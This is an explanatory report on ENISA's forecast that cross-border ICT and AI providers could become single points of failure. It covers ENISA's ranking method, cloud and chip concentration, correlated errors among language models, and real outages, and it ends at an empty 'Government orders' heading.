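# Cross-border ICT and AI providers as a single point of failure

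## What did ENISA warn of, and how did it rank the threat?

ENISA, the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity, lists "Cross-border ICT service providers as a single point of failure" among 21 cybersecurity threats it expects to grow by 2030. ICT stands for information and communication technology. Because so many essential services now run through the companies that supply connectivity and computing, ENISA thinks an attack on one such company could cripple a whole region. It ranked the threat ninth in a March 2023 report and sixth in an update a year later.

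The EU set up ENISA in 2004 and later strengthened it through the Cybersecurity Act. The agency contributes to EU policy, works on security certificates for technology products and helps member states prepare for attacks. Its budget is modest, at about €26.7 million in 2025, according to ENISA's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026). Its threat forecasts are advice to authorities and security teams and are not legally binding.

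An ICT service provider is a company that supplies information and communication technology to others, such as an internet connection, cloud computing (storage and processing power rented over a network) or software it runs for its customers. A cross-border provider serves customers in several countries, often under the law of another one. A single point of failure is a part whose failure stops the whole system because nothing else can take over its work. Suppose a dental practice in Lisbon keeps its appointments in software run by a firm in Dublin. If the firm's servers go down and the practice has no other copy of the diary, the receptionist cannot tell who is coming or when. If the practice printed the diary every evening, it could get through the next day without the software. Whether a provider is a single point of failure therefore depends on its customers' fallbacks as well as on the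 provider.

### The 2023 entry

Mattioli, Malatras and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Emerging Cyber Security Threats and Challenges for 2030*, describe a near future in which transport, healthcare, electric grids and industry rely on ICT providers to connect to the internet and manage all communication between devices. They count satellites as part of the providers' infrastructure. They give smart cities, which use sensors and networks to run things like energy and traffic, as an example of how much more will soon depend on this infrastructure. They call the providers and their infrastructure "the backbone of society" and conclude that both may be a single point of failure.

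Mattioli and colleagues argue that an attacker could do a great deal of damage by breaking into a single company that connects many critical services. Foreign governments might do this to destabilise a country, terrorists to spread fear, and criminals to hold a city to ransom. They think it likely that someone will use ICT infrastructure as a weapon in a future conflict, through patient attacks that draw on the knowledge of intelligence agencies. The methods could include backdoors (hidden ways into a system), denial of service (blocking a system's normal use, often with a flood of traffic) and physical tampering.

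ENISA's example is a state-sponsored attacker who, during an active conflict, installs malware that disrupts all of a provider's critical functions. Roads, city services and communications stop working. Civilians cannot go about their daily lives, and the people who should organise the repair struggle to work together because they have also lost their means of communication. This last detail is the most instructive, since the failure takes away some of the tools for recovering from it. Mattioli and colleagues do not explain why the region has no second provider to fall back on, so they assume the single point of failure rather than demonstrate it.

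ENISA also concentrates on deliberate threats. It treats accidents as weaknesses that an attacker may exploit, and it lists natural disasters in a separate entry further down. A faulty software update that knocked out hospitals in several countries without an attacker would therefore fall outside this entry, although the effect on patients would be much the same. Citing ENISA's warning after an accidental outage stretches its meaning. The agency did not widen the entry a year later. *Foresight 2030 Threats* (2024), a booklet that accompanies the update, has a shorter description, an almost unchanged malware example, and state-sponsored groups and hackers for hire as the likely attackers.

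### Where AI and foreign clouds come in

ENISA's description of the threat would fit a telecoms operator in Spain with customers in Portugal as well as it would fit an American cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The entry does not discuss market share, and its title does not name AI. A separate entry on ENISA's list covers the abuse of AI, such as tampering with training data, but not dependence on AI suppliers.

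In October 2023, ten experts and practitioners met online to review the trends behind the threats, including the growing reliance on outsourced IT services. ENISA's *Foresight Cybersecurity Threats for 2030* (Mattioli and Malatras, 2024) records concern in that discussion about reliance on "a limited number of non-EU cloud providers" and about the growing use of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), which comes mostly from the United States or other countries outside the EU. It adds that EU regulation might address the problem but hinder innovation to some extent. Experts who reviewed a scenario about work and energy also raised the concentration of software service providers, though they treated it more as a problem for European competitiveness than as a cause of outages.

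The two concerns overlap. The follow-up topics that Mattioli and colleagues attached to the 2023 entry include how to oversee companies from outside the EU. Their list of political trends also includes governments' growing dependence on private technology companies, "in many cases single entities". But the experts who scored the entry were rating an attack on a provider, so their scores are not evidence that Europe depends too heavily on American AI.

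### From science fiction to a score

ENISA based its 2023 ranking on workshops and interviews it ran between March and August 2022. Researchers drew up a long list of trends, and experts in politics, economics, society, technology, law and the environment narrowed it down. The organisers then combined trends at random, five at a time, into scenarios of life in 2030. Five groups of two or three cybersecurity experts each wrote a short science-fiction story about a character living in one of the scenarios, then considered what an attacker could do in that world. If discussion stalled, a moderator could draw a card from a deck that the University of Washington had designed to prompt ideas about attackers' motives, resources and methods.

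Mattioli and colleagues trace the ICT provider threat to a scenario about smart cities. The scenario also covered scarce fresh water, election security, the political power of non-state actors and the growing geopolitical influence of communication providers. That may be why the entry focuses on crippled cities and not, for instance, on frozen bank payments.

The stories served only to find threats. To rank them, ENISA's cybersecurity experts met in a further workshop and rated each threat's impact and likelihood from 1 to 5, and the organisers multiplied the two numbers. A threat gained 2 points if the experts thought it novel and lost 2 if ENISA had already published it elsewhere, because the agency wanted to bring lesser-known threats forward. ICT providers got the top mark for impact, a middling one for likelihood, and the deduction:

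5 × 3 = 15, and 15 − 2 = 13

That put the threat in ninth place, although a box beside the entry mistakenly numbers it tenth. The deduction did not lower its rank, because the threat is still ninth when the bonuses and deductions are removed from all the top ten scores. Only one other threat in the top ten, the compromise of widely used software components, had an impact of 5, and none had a likelihood below 3. The experts thought such a failure would be very bad but only moderately likely.

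For the 2024 update, ENISA dropped the bonuses and deductions and replaced the workshop with an online Delphi survey, in which experts give estimates, see the group's answers and may revise their own. The survey ran from 25 September to 10 October 2023. ICT providers received an average rating of 4.14 for impact and 3.65 for likelihood. Mattioli and Malatras give the product of the two as 15.12 (the rounded ratings give 15.11). The threat ranked sixth of 21.

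Most of the rise from 13 to 15.12 comes from the missing deduction. Impact times likelihood alone rose only from 15 to 15.12. The table compares this threat's scores with those of the threats that changed places with it.

| Threat | 2023 report: impact × likelihood | 2023 report: final score | 2024 update: score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-border ICT providers | 15 | 13 | 15.12 |
| Disinformation campaigns | 20 | 20 | 14.38 |
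| Advanced hybrid threats | 16 | 14 | 14.03 |
| Space infrastructure | 16 | 18 | 12.52 |
| Attacks using smart-device data | 16 | 18 | 12.29 |
| Unpatched and out-of-date systems | not printed (15th place) | not printed | 16.21 |

ICT providers rose from ninth place to sixth. Four threats that had ranked above them dropped below them, while one, the exploitation of unpatched systems, moved above them from fifteenth place.

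ENISA's news release on the update, *Skills shortage and unpatched systems soar to high-ranking 2030 cyber threats*, said the threat had "significantly moved up" and attributed this to growing concern about ICT links between member states' critical infrastructure. The panel did rate the threat as more likely than before, but it also rated it as less severe, and the two changes almost exactly cancelled out.

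In the update, Mattioli and Malatras mistakenly write that the threat's impact rating increased. By their own figures, it fell from 5 to 4.14, while likelihood rose from 3 to 3.65. The mistake probably began in their table of changes, which repeats the likelihood change in the impact column in every row. Abuse of AI, for example, is listed with a 0.86 rise in impact, although its impact rating dropped from 4 to 3.43. The ratings themselves look sound, so readers can ignore the column of impact changes.

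### How much weight the ranking can bear

These figures reflect the informed opinions of a small group. ENISA invited 33 experts to the Delphi survey. Of these, 24 logged in at least once, and 13 were highly active, meaning that they logged in more than twice, completed the whole survey and left comments. Mattioli and Malatras note that the likelihoods are not based on past frequencies or other statistical grounds.

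The panel also disagreed more than usual about how bad a failure would be. The impact ratings for ICT providers had a standard deviation, a measure of how far individual answers typically lie from the average, of 0.91 on the five-point scale. Mattioli and Malatras interpret the low dispersion across the survey as a whole as consensus, but they identify this threat as one with higher variation. By a rough calculation, even if all 24 participants rated the threat, another panel of the same size could easily have produced an average impact 0.2 higher or lower, which would move the final score by about 0.7. The gap to fifth place is 0.22 points, and the gap to seventh is 0.74. The true spread of opinion may be wider, since a Delphi survey encourages participants to bring their answers closer together. The sixth-place ranking therefore indicates roughly that the threat belongs in or near the upper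 half of the top ten.

Comparing the two years is even harder because the 2022 workshop produced whole numbers and the 2023 survey produced averages. A threat that scored 5 in 2022 could stay at 5 only if every respondent in 2023 gave it the top mark. Some of the fall in impact may therefore come from the new method, and nobody can say how much of the rise in likelihood reflects a change in the world and how much reflects a change in who was asked. The move from ninth to sixth is therefore weak evidence that the danger grew.

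Both groups judged the threat to be severe but less likely than several others on the list, and this broad judgement is more reliable because it held when the method changed. In the 2023 report's top ten, ICT providers shared the highest impact rating and came joint last on likelihood. In the update a year later, they had the second-highest impact rating of all 21 threats and ranked ninth on likelihood.

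One participant argued that the survey itself was an example of what they called the "Historic Risk Management Fallacy", in which experts start from threats they already know, rate whether each will become more or less likely, and so miss threats that arise outside their current frame of reference. The participant wanted to add other methods that force people to reframe the problem. The objection has merit. The science-fiction workshops of 2022 attempted such reframing, but the 2023 survey mostly re-scored their output. Participants could propose additions, and Mattioli and Malatras print four without scores, including this objection. None of the 21 scored threats describes a foreign government ordering a provider to cut off its European customers. The panel was not given that possibility to rate, so its absence from the ranking is no indication of how serious it is.

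ENISA does not appear to have issued a newer ranking for 2030. Its topic page, *Cyber Threats*, gives the 2024 list as its foresight top ten. ENISA's *Exploring the evolution of the cyber threat landscape* explains that the yearly threat report of September 2026 analyses incidents from 2025, so it is not a forecast. A further ENISA assessment, covering 2025 and 2026, urges the EU to reduce the risks in supply chains and international dependencies. Kitson's (2026) summary of it, in *European cyber security watchdog*, mentions no new forecast. The scores from autumn 2023, now more than three years old, are thus the latest ENISA has given this threat.

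## How can one provider's failure stop many services at once?

ENISA assumes in its entry that the region under attack has no second provider. Three non-EU hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) control over 70% of the European cloud market, according to the European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). EU providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there since.

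The Commission probably took its figures for EU providers from the market research firm Synergy Research Group, whose *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025) gives the same 29% and 15%, and puts Amazon, Microsoft and Google together at 70%. European providers more than tripled their revenue between 2017 and 2024, but their share fell because the market grew sixfold, to €61 billion. The two largest, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, hold 2% each. A chart in the EU Institute for Security Studies' *Technical is political* (2025) starts at 27% in 2017 and also ends at 15%. In November 2026, Euronews' *Can Europe’s tech firms really replace Amazon, Google and Microsoft?* (2026) still described the European alternatives as growing but a fraction of the big three's size.

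Europe's cloud market is more concentrated than the worldwide market. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports Synergy's worldwide shares for the third quarter of 2026 as 26% for Amazon, 19% for Microsoft and 16% for Google. Their combined share was 61%, down from 63% a year earlier (Synergy Research Group, *Cloud Market Share Trends*, 2025).

These revenue shares do not show which services would stop if a provider failed. A hospital, for example, may run its website on Amazon's cloud but keep its patient records on its own servers. Revenue shares can also leave out dependence through a supplier. *Britain's US cloud habit is now a billion-pound risk* (Stan, 2026) reports a Computer Weekly count of more than 1,100 British public bodies, 95% of which spent money on hyperscale cloud in 2023/24. The figure rises to 99% when counting software that runs on those clouds. Some public bodies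 therefore depend on a hyperscaler only through a software supplier, and may not know it.

### The layers beneath an AI product

An AI product is built on several other industries, each led by a few firms. Chip design is at the bottom. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) summarises an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power. Google and Amazon, which design their own chips, account for most of the rest.

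Nvidia designs its chips but has them made by a foundry, a factory that manufactures chips for other companies. The largest foundry company by far is TSMC of Taiwan, which held 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung came next with 5.9% and China's SMIC third with 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). These shares include phone chips and many other products besides AI chips. But 蘇 (2026), in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*, reports that both general AI processors like Nvidia's and custom AI chips are keeping TSMC's advanced production lines full. Rival designs are therefore competing for space in the same factories.

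Cloud companies then buy the chips and rent them out. Epoch AI estimates that five firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The companies that build the models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are at the top. Some have also begun to sell computing services. Haranas puts Anthropic at 2% of worldwide cloud revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and OpenAI at around 1%, though cloud revenue is a poor measure of how many people rely on their models.

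AI products from different companies can thus share most of their underlying infrastructure. Suppose an insurer uses OpenAI's model to read claims and keeps xAI's as a backup. OpenAI mostly rents its computing power and predominantly uses Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, and xAI is also a large owner of Nvidia chips. Both models therefore depend on the same chip designer. If the insurer reaches them through software that runs in a single Amazon data centre, its access to both also depends on one cloud provider. Google is a partial exception. Epoch AI found that it held more AI computing power than anyone else at the end of 2025, mainly because of its own chips.

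Sharing a cloud poses a greater short-term risk than sharing a chip factory. If the cloud that runs both of the insurer's models failed, claims processing would stop immediately. If TSMC stopped production, the chips already in data centres would keep working, and customers would notice the shortage over months as demand grew and old machines wore out.

### Faults, attacks and government orders

A cloud company keeps its machines working together through a few shared control systems. One of them, name lookup, turns the names programs use to call each other into the numerical addresses of machines. Suppose a faulty update deletes the entry for a popular database. The database is still running and its data are intact, but no program can find it. An online pharmacy that stores its orders there stops working, and then so does the courier whose software collects the pharmacy's orders. Programs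 that get no answer usually try again every few seconds, so when engineers restore the entry, the backlog of requests can overload the database and make it unavailable again.

A login failure can spread more slowly. People who are already signed in can keep working until their sessions expire. They are then locked out, possibly along with the engineers who need to sign in to fix the failure. A bad software update can be faster than either, because the provider sends the same code to many machines, and a fault that crashes one is likely to crash the others. Careful providers send an update to a small group of machines first and watch for faults. This catches faults that show up quickly but does little against one that stays dormant for a week.

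An attack on the provider can use the same control systems. The attacker might steal an administrator's password or slip malicious code into an update, and would then reach customers through a channel that their own defences allow. Unlike a faulty update, an attacker can wait for the worst moment and delete the backups first. Recovery may also take longer, because the provider has to be sure the intruder has gone before it restores anything. Providers with more customers are also worth more effort to attack.

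Customers can also lose access without a technical failure. A government might place an organisation under sanctions, or order a company under its jurisdiction to stop serving a particular country. The provider then disables the accounts the order covers. Those customers lose access to their email, files and programs, while the service keeps working for everyone else. A provider can also decide to withdraw access itself, for instance over a breach of its terms. The Commission has warned that unilateral decisions by actors outside the EU could disrupt services.

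When a government, a court or the provider decides to cut off access, software that calls a model on the provider's servers stops at once. Software on a customer's own computers may keep working until the licence runs out or it needs a security update. The outage lasts until whoever made the decision reverses it, and engineers cannot end it by fixing a fault. It can also affect only some customers, so a provider's excellent average reliability does not protect a ministry that loses its account.

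### One model, the same mistake everywhere

Unlike the failures described so far, a flaw in an AI model can go unnoticed because the model keeps producing answers. If ten banks each employ a loan officer who wrongly rejects some sound applicants, a person rejected by the first bank has a good chance at the second. If all ten banks use the same flawed model, they may all reject that person without noticing anything wrong.

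Researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan worked out the theory in 2021. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises it, a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each firm, but the firms' shared errors can leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would. In 2022, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues extended the worry to foundation models, the large general models on which other companies build products. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), they argued that a shared base model carries its biases into everything built on it.

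That paper also describes the errors of a shared model as perfectly correlated, which is too strong for language models, since their answers vary somewhat from one run to the next. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how much. The experiment had copies of the same model forecast the answers to 50 questions and compared their errors. Across the model families it tested, the average correlation between copies was 0.68, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. With a correlation of ρ, N forecasters are worth roughly

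N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For ten copies that comes to about 1.4. A market of ten honest agents got 67.6% of the questions right, no better than the 70.2% that a single agent managed alone.

A customer who checks one company's model against another's may get the same wrong answer from both. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% of the time on the second. If they had chosen among the wrong answers at random, the rates would have been 33% and 13%.

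Models from the same company agreed more often, but the effect was small, at 2.2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 6.6 on the second. The more accurate two models were, the more their mistakes coincided, even when they came from different companies. A customer who picks the two best models from different companies therefore gets less variety than they might expect.

Kim and colleagues also simulated how this could affect job applicants. Twenty firms ranked the same applicants, and each interviewed its top quarter. If the firms had ranked people independently, only about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews (0.75 to the 20th power). When each firm used a language model picked at random, the figure was around 20%. If all the firms had used the same model, they would have rejected the same 75%. Some of the 20% may have been poor candidates whom any sensible firm would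 reject, so they were not necessarily all treated unfairly.

But in another simulation in the same study, firms hired the best people when they all used the latest models. Those models made more similar errors than a random mix of models did, but their greater accuracy outweighed the lost variety. Firms that used language models did worst when they all used a single model picked at random.

Researchers also dispute whether the models agree unusually often. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, point out that two models can fail on the same questions because those questions are hard. They re-analysed data from the same two leaderboards with a method from educational testing, which estimates each model's ability and the difficulty of each answer choice. Most of the excess agreement shrank, and some of it turned slightly negative. But the method estimates difficulty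 from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, it will rate the questions in that blind spot as hard and detect no excess agreement. Jo and colleagues showed this with 40 models of one simple type, whose errors looked unrelated until the researchers added other types for comparison. They conclude that the leaderboard data cannot yet settle which explanation is right.

If a backup model gets the same question wrong as the first model, it will not catch the error, whether the cause is shared training or a hard question. Using models with more varied training would help if shared training were to blame, but would help much less if the questions were just hard. Kim and colleagues' percentages are becoming dated, since even the "latest" models in the hiring simulation were from 2024.

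The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by over 100 experts that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit in Britain, devotes a section to market concentration and single points of failure. The topic seems less prominent in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary from a civil-society project, gives labour market disruption and risks to human autonomy as its examples of systemic risk, and puts malfunctions such as fabricated information and bad code in a separate category.

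### The case for a large provider

The best reason to put everything with one large provider is that it may fail less often. It can afford spare machines, an overnight security team and specialists whom a small firm could not hire. Synergy estimates that American cloud companies invest about €10 billion in Europe every quarter. That spending is evidence of scale, not reliability, but at least some of it probably makes their services more reliable.

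In an example with invented numbers, ten services run on ten independent providers, each of which is down 1% of the time. On average, 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 services are down at any moment, and all ten almost never fail together (the probability is 0.01 to the power of ten). If all ten services move to one provider that is down only 0.2% of the time, the average falls to 10 × 0.002 = 0.02. But every outage now stops all ten services at once, for a total of about 17.5 hours a year.

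The large provider causes less harm overall than the ten small ones unless ten services failing together do more than five times as much harm as ten failing on different days. That is hard to imagine for ten online shops, but quite plausible for a city's ambulance dispatch, hospitals, pharmacies and phone network, because they stand in for one another in an emergency.

The average also hides how the downtime is distributed. An outage of 17.5 hours each year and a single week-long outage in ten years both average about 0.2% downtime. Many businesses could keep working through the first with pen and paper, but some would not survive the second. A good record is weak evidence about rare events that have not happened yet, such as a successful attack by a foreign state or an order to cut off a country.

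Ten small providers are rarely as independent as the example assumes. If eight of them rent their machines from the same hyperscaler, their customers are exposed to the hyperscaler's faults as well as the small firms' own.

A further problem resembles the one Kleinberg and Raghavan found with algorithms: each customer can make a sensible choice and the city can still end up with a single point of failure that nobody chose. A pharmacy choosing a provider cares about its own downtime, and it is right to prefer downtime of 0.2% to 1%. But if the hospital fails on the same day, the extra harm falls mostly on patients.

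### Why backups fail together

A backup is the obvious protection, but it helps only if it does not fail for the same reason as the main system. Engineers call the failure of several parts for one shared reason a common-cause failure. Suppose, again purely as an illustration, that a main system and its backup each fail with probability p, and that a share b of those failures has a cause that hits both. The probability of losing both is then about

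bp + ((1 − b)p)²

If each of two systems has a 0.01 probability of failing (p), and a tenth of those failures come from a cause that takes down both (b = 0.1), the probability of losing both is 0.001 from shared causes plus 0.000081 from separate failures that coincide, or about 0.0011. With fully independent systems, it would be 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The shared cause therefore makes losing both about eleven times as likely.

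Over 90% of that risk comes from the first term, so adding a third system with the same weakness would cut the total only from about 0.00108 to 0.00100. Reducing the share of failures with a shared cause from one in ten to one in a hundred would cut it to about 0.0002. A customer with money for only one improvement should usually spend it on making the backup different from the main system.

Cloud companies let customers keep backup copies in several data centres or in several regions, which are groups of data centres in different places. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have over 140 hyperscale data centres in Europe between them, according to Mobile Europe's *European cloud providers tread water in growing market*. Distance is a good defence against physical causes of failure. A fire or power cut in Dublin will not stop a copy in Frankfurt, provided the customer has paid for that copy and tested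 switching to it.

Whether a fault in a provider's control system spreads between regions depends on how the provider built the system. A bad entry in one region's name lookup does not affect the others if each region has its own, but regions that share one login system can fail together however far apart they are. Separating regions can also contain an intruder who gets into one of them, but not one who steals an administrator's account that works in all of them.

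A second region does not protect a customer if a government orders the provider to cut that customer off, because the same company controls the Dublin and Frankfurt data centres and must obey the order in both. It also does not help if a model is flawed, because both regions would run the same model.

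## What have real failures shown?

The largest recent failures at shared providers were mostly accidents. They grounded flights, closed mailboxes and disrupted hospitals, but unlike ENISA's conflict scenario, none left a whole region helpless. The table compares eight cases since July 2024, including two in which a government restricted access. The last column assumes that customers had already set up a second provider and practised switching to it.

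| Case | Cause | What customers shared | Reach | Duration | Would a second provider have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Faulty update | Security software | About 8.5 million Windows computers | 78 minutes to withdraw the update, days to repair computers | Yes, on computers running a different product |
| Amazon Web Services, October 2025 | Blank entry in name lookup | One cloud region in Virginia | Apps and websites in many countries | 14.5 hours | Yes, but a copy in another region was often enough |
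| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Dormant software defect | Email and office software | 74 countries | About 24 hours | For new messages, but not for old ones |
| Collins Aerospace, September 2025 | Ransomware | Airport check-in software | At least seven European airports | Several days | Yes |
| Amazon data centres in the Gulf, March 2026 | Drone strikes | Two neighbouring cloud regions | Customers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain | Repeated disruption during March | Only outside the war zone |
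| Google Gemini, June 2026 | Overloaded database | AI service | A service with about 950 million monthly users | About 7 hours, nearly 15 to full recovery | Probably |
| International Criminal Court, 2025 | US sanctions | American email provider | One official | Open-ended | Yes |
| Chips for Chinese AI companies, November 2026 | US export rule | Advanced AI chips in overseas data centres | Chinese AI companies | In force | Only with chips outside the rule |

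### Accidents

CrowdStrike, an American company, makes security software that watches computers for intruders. On 19 July 2024 it sent Windows computers an update that called for 21 inputs when the software on them supplied only 20, according to the company's August 2024 root-cause report. The software tried to read the missing input, and because it runs in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed. Many computers crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines by hand.

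Microsoft estimated that the CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The crashes grounded flights and postponed surgeries because CrowdStrike's customers included airlines and hospitals. Parametrix, which insures companies against cloud outages, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies excluding Microsoft, and expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of that. CrowdStrike does not rent out computing power, so data on cloud market shares would not have revealed this risk.

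The Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage of October 2025 began in name lookup, the system that turns names into machine addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes what happened. In AWS's northern Virginia region, one program regularly draws up a list of addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many customers and many of AWS's own services use. Three copies of another program apply the newest list, so that updates continue if one copy fails. On the night of 19 October, one copy became unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its list was current, but meanwhile another copy applied a newer list and began deleting old ones. The slow copy then overwrote the new list with its old one, and the other copy deleted that old list as out of date. This left DynamoDB's address blank, which the automatic repair could not fix.

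Engineers restored the address in a little over two and a half hours, but the whole outage lasted 14 hours and 32 minutes. The system that starts new virtual servers had lost track of the physical machines that host them. It tried to re-register them all but could not clear the backlog, and AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this. Servers that were already running stayed healthy. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025), based on outside monitoring, puts the disruption at over 15 hours and lists Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat among the services affected. In Britain, customers of Lloyds Bank and users of the tax authority's website also had trouble, although the fault was in Virginia. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, estimated insured losses of between $38 million and $581 million.

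Customers who kept a copy of their DynamoDB data in another region could still use it, although changes were slow to sync between that copy and Virginia. A second provider would have added little for them. But some customers could not sign in to AWS's control panel in other regions. For about an hour and a half, some users of Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, could not run queries in any region because Redshift relied on a login system in Virginia, a dependency customers could hardly have known about in advance.

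The most disruptive cloud outage of 2026 so far was probably Microsoft's in November. CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026) ranked a six-hour failure at the internet company Cloudflare first, but its latest entry is from June. In its final incident report, Microsoft (2026) blamed a Windows defect in the gateway servers that carry traffic for its email service, Exchange Online. The defect arrived in a July update and lay dormant for over three months, according to Constantin's *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (2026). Microsoft had tested the update under heavy load, but mainly on weaker hardware, and the fault was worse on newer machines.

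On 12 November, maintenance had reduced the number of available servers, traffic from the meeting software Teams had shifted onto the email gateways, and North American demand was at its peak. Microsoft says its gateways could normally have handled all three at once. Because of the defect, servers began to freeze. As a standard safeguard, traffic moved automatically from each frozen server to a working one, but the working servers had the same defect and froze under the added traffic. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

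A gradual roll-out would probably have caught CrowdStrike's fault but not Microsoft's dormant one. The months between Microsoft's change and the outage also slowed the repair, because the company's usual tools for undoing recent changes did not work quickly on such an old one. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, a consultancy's summary of the final report, dates the disruption from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day.

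The Microsoft outage reached 74 countries, according to Stanciuc's *Microsoft's Outlook and Teams outage passes 12 hours* (2026), published while Microsoft was still looking for a lasting fix. It disrupted Portugal's government, health services and schools, according to Euronews' *Microsoft 365 global outage disrupts Portuguese government, health services and schools* (2026). It also affected courts and hospital systems, according to ABC News' *Microsoft Outlook outage impacts governments, courts, hospitals and universities* (2026). Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, also failed, so some office workers lost their email and AI assistant at the same time.

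Estimates of the insured losses vary widely. *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (Howard, 2026) reports that CyberCube thought they would most likely be under $100 million and at most $350 million. The credit rating agency Morningstar DBRS estimated $300 million to $500 million, and the insurance broker Acrisure estimated $700 million. The true cost was probably higher, because insurers commonly pay only after the first 8 to 12 hours, and only if the policy covers an accidental failure at an outside provider. But CyberCube found that the reported harm was mostly inconvenience and lost productivity, and that many customers had workarounds.

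A standby mailbox with another provider would have let an office send and receive new messages, but staff could not have opened old messages or shared files there unless someone had copied them beforehand.

### Attacks on suppliers

The attack on Collins Aerospace most resembles ENISA's warning. The American company's Muse software lets several airlines share check-in desks and boarding gates. On 19 September 2025, ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) disrupted at least seven major European airports, according to *2025 Cyber Activity Balance* (Rottinger, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp, 2026). Staff checked in passengers by hand, and three days later Brussels Airport was still asking airlines to cancel about half of their departures.

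It is unclear who carried out the attack. A criminal group called Everest said it broke in on 10 September and took data on 1.5 million passengers, but denied using ransomware. A different attacker may have had access at the same time. Having a working backup system greatly reduced the harm to British Airways at Heathrow. The BBC reported at the time that the airline switched to its backup and ran largely as normal, while most other airlines there had problems.

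A little-known domestic supplier can also be a single point of failure. On 23 August 2025, attackers broke into Miljödata, a Swedish company that runs software for local government. The attack affected most of the country's local government, around 200 of its 290 municipalities and 21 regions, as well as Volvo's North American business. The attackers demanded 1.5 bitcoins, worth about €135,000, and data on 1.5 million Swedes leaked the following month. Moving from an American supplier to a European one would not remove this kind of risk.

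Some attacks on a shared supplier steal data without stopping any service. Also in 2025, attackers misused Salesloft Drift, a business chat application, to get into dozens of large organisations, including FedEx and Air France-KLM. They stole digital keys that the application used to connect to its customers' other systems. Rottinger and colleagues traced the effects to at least 11 countries. The customers' own services kept running, so this large data theft is only weak evidence for the kind of paralysis that ENISA describes.

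Military attacks have also disrupted cloud services. In March 2026, during the conflict with Iran, a drone strike hit Amazon's cloud region in the United Arab Emirates and caused a fire, and another strike nearby took its Bahrain region offline. CRN reports that drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again on 23 March. Amazon urged customers in the Middle East to back up their data or move elsewhere. A company that ran its systems in the Emirates and kept its backup in Bahrain would have had both copies at risk from the same war. Using a competitor in the same two countries would have carried much the same risk, but a copy in Europe would have been out of the drones' range, even with Amazon.

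### AI services

Google's AI service Gemini, which has about 950 million monthly users, failed on 10 June 2026. Users lost access or saw frequent errors for about seven hours, and Google took almost 15 hours to restore the service fully. Gemini failed because a design flaw overloaded a few parts of a database with requests. The database held records about the tools Gemini uses, and the cause had little to do with AI. Anthropic's Claude had a shorter failure on 15 April. Other companies' software regained access in a little over an hour, and Anthropic fully resolved the incident in just under three.

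A second provider would probably have helped in both cases, but only while relatively few customers needed it. CRN quotes ThousandEyes' warning that AI companies cannot add capacity as quickly as ordinary web companies, because the hardware is specialised, expensive and scarce. On 4 June 2024, ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search service Perplexity all failed on the same morning. TechCrunch suggested that people leaving ChatGPT might have overloaded the other two, though nobody confirmed this. If that is right, two providers that share no equipment can still fail together because they share customers.

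AI companies have frequent incidents. A table in the newsletter Outage Roundup (2026) lists 388 at Anthropic and 337 at OpenAI over 12 months, compared with 23 for Microsoft 365. The totals include minor problems, and a company that publishes every small fault will look worse than one that publishes only serious ones. The comparison with Microsoft is therefore weak evidence of which service is more reliable.

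Chu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services for Large Language Models*, studied eight services from three providers. ChatGPT failed less often than Claude but took longer to recover. OpenAI was also better at keeping a fault in one service from spreading to its others. That finding helps customers choosing between one company's products, but customers with a backup at another company need to know how often both companies fail together. Counting the days on which both had incidents would not show this, because even if Anthropic's 388 incidents and OpenAI's 337 were independent and random, both companies would have at least one on about 144 days a year. Researchers would need to compare the hours when each company had serious outages and look for shared causes.

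### Government orders

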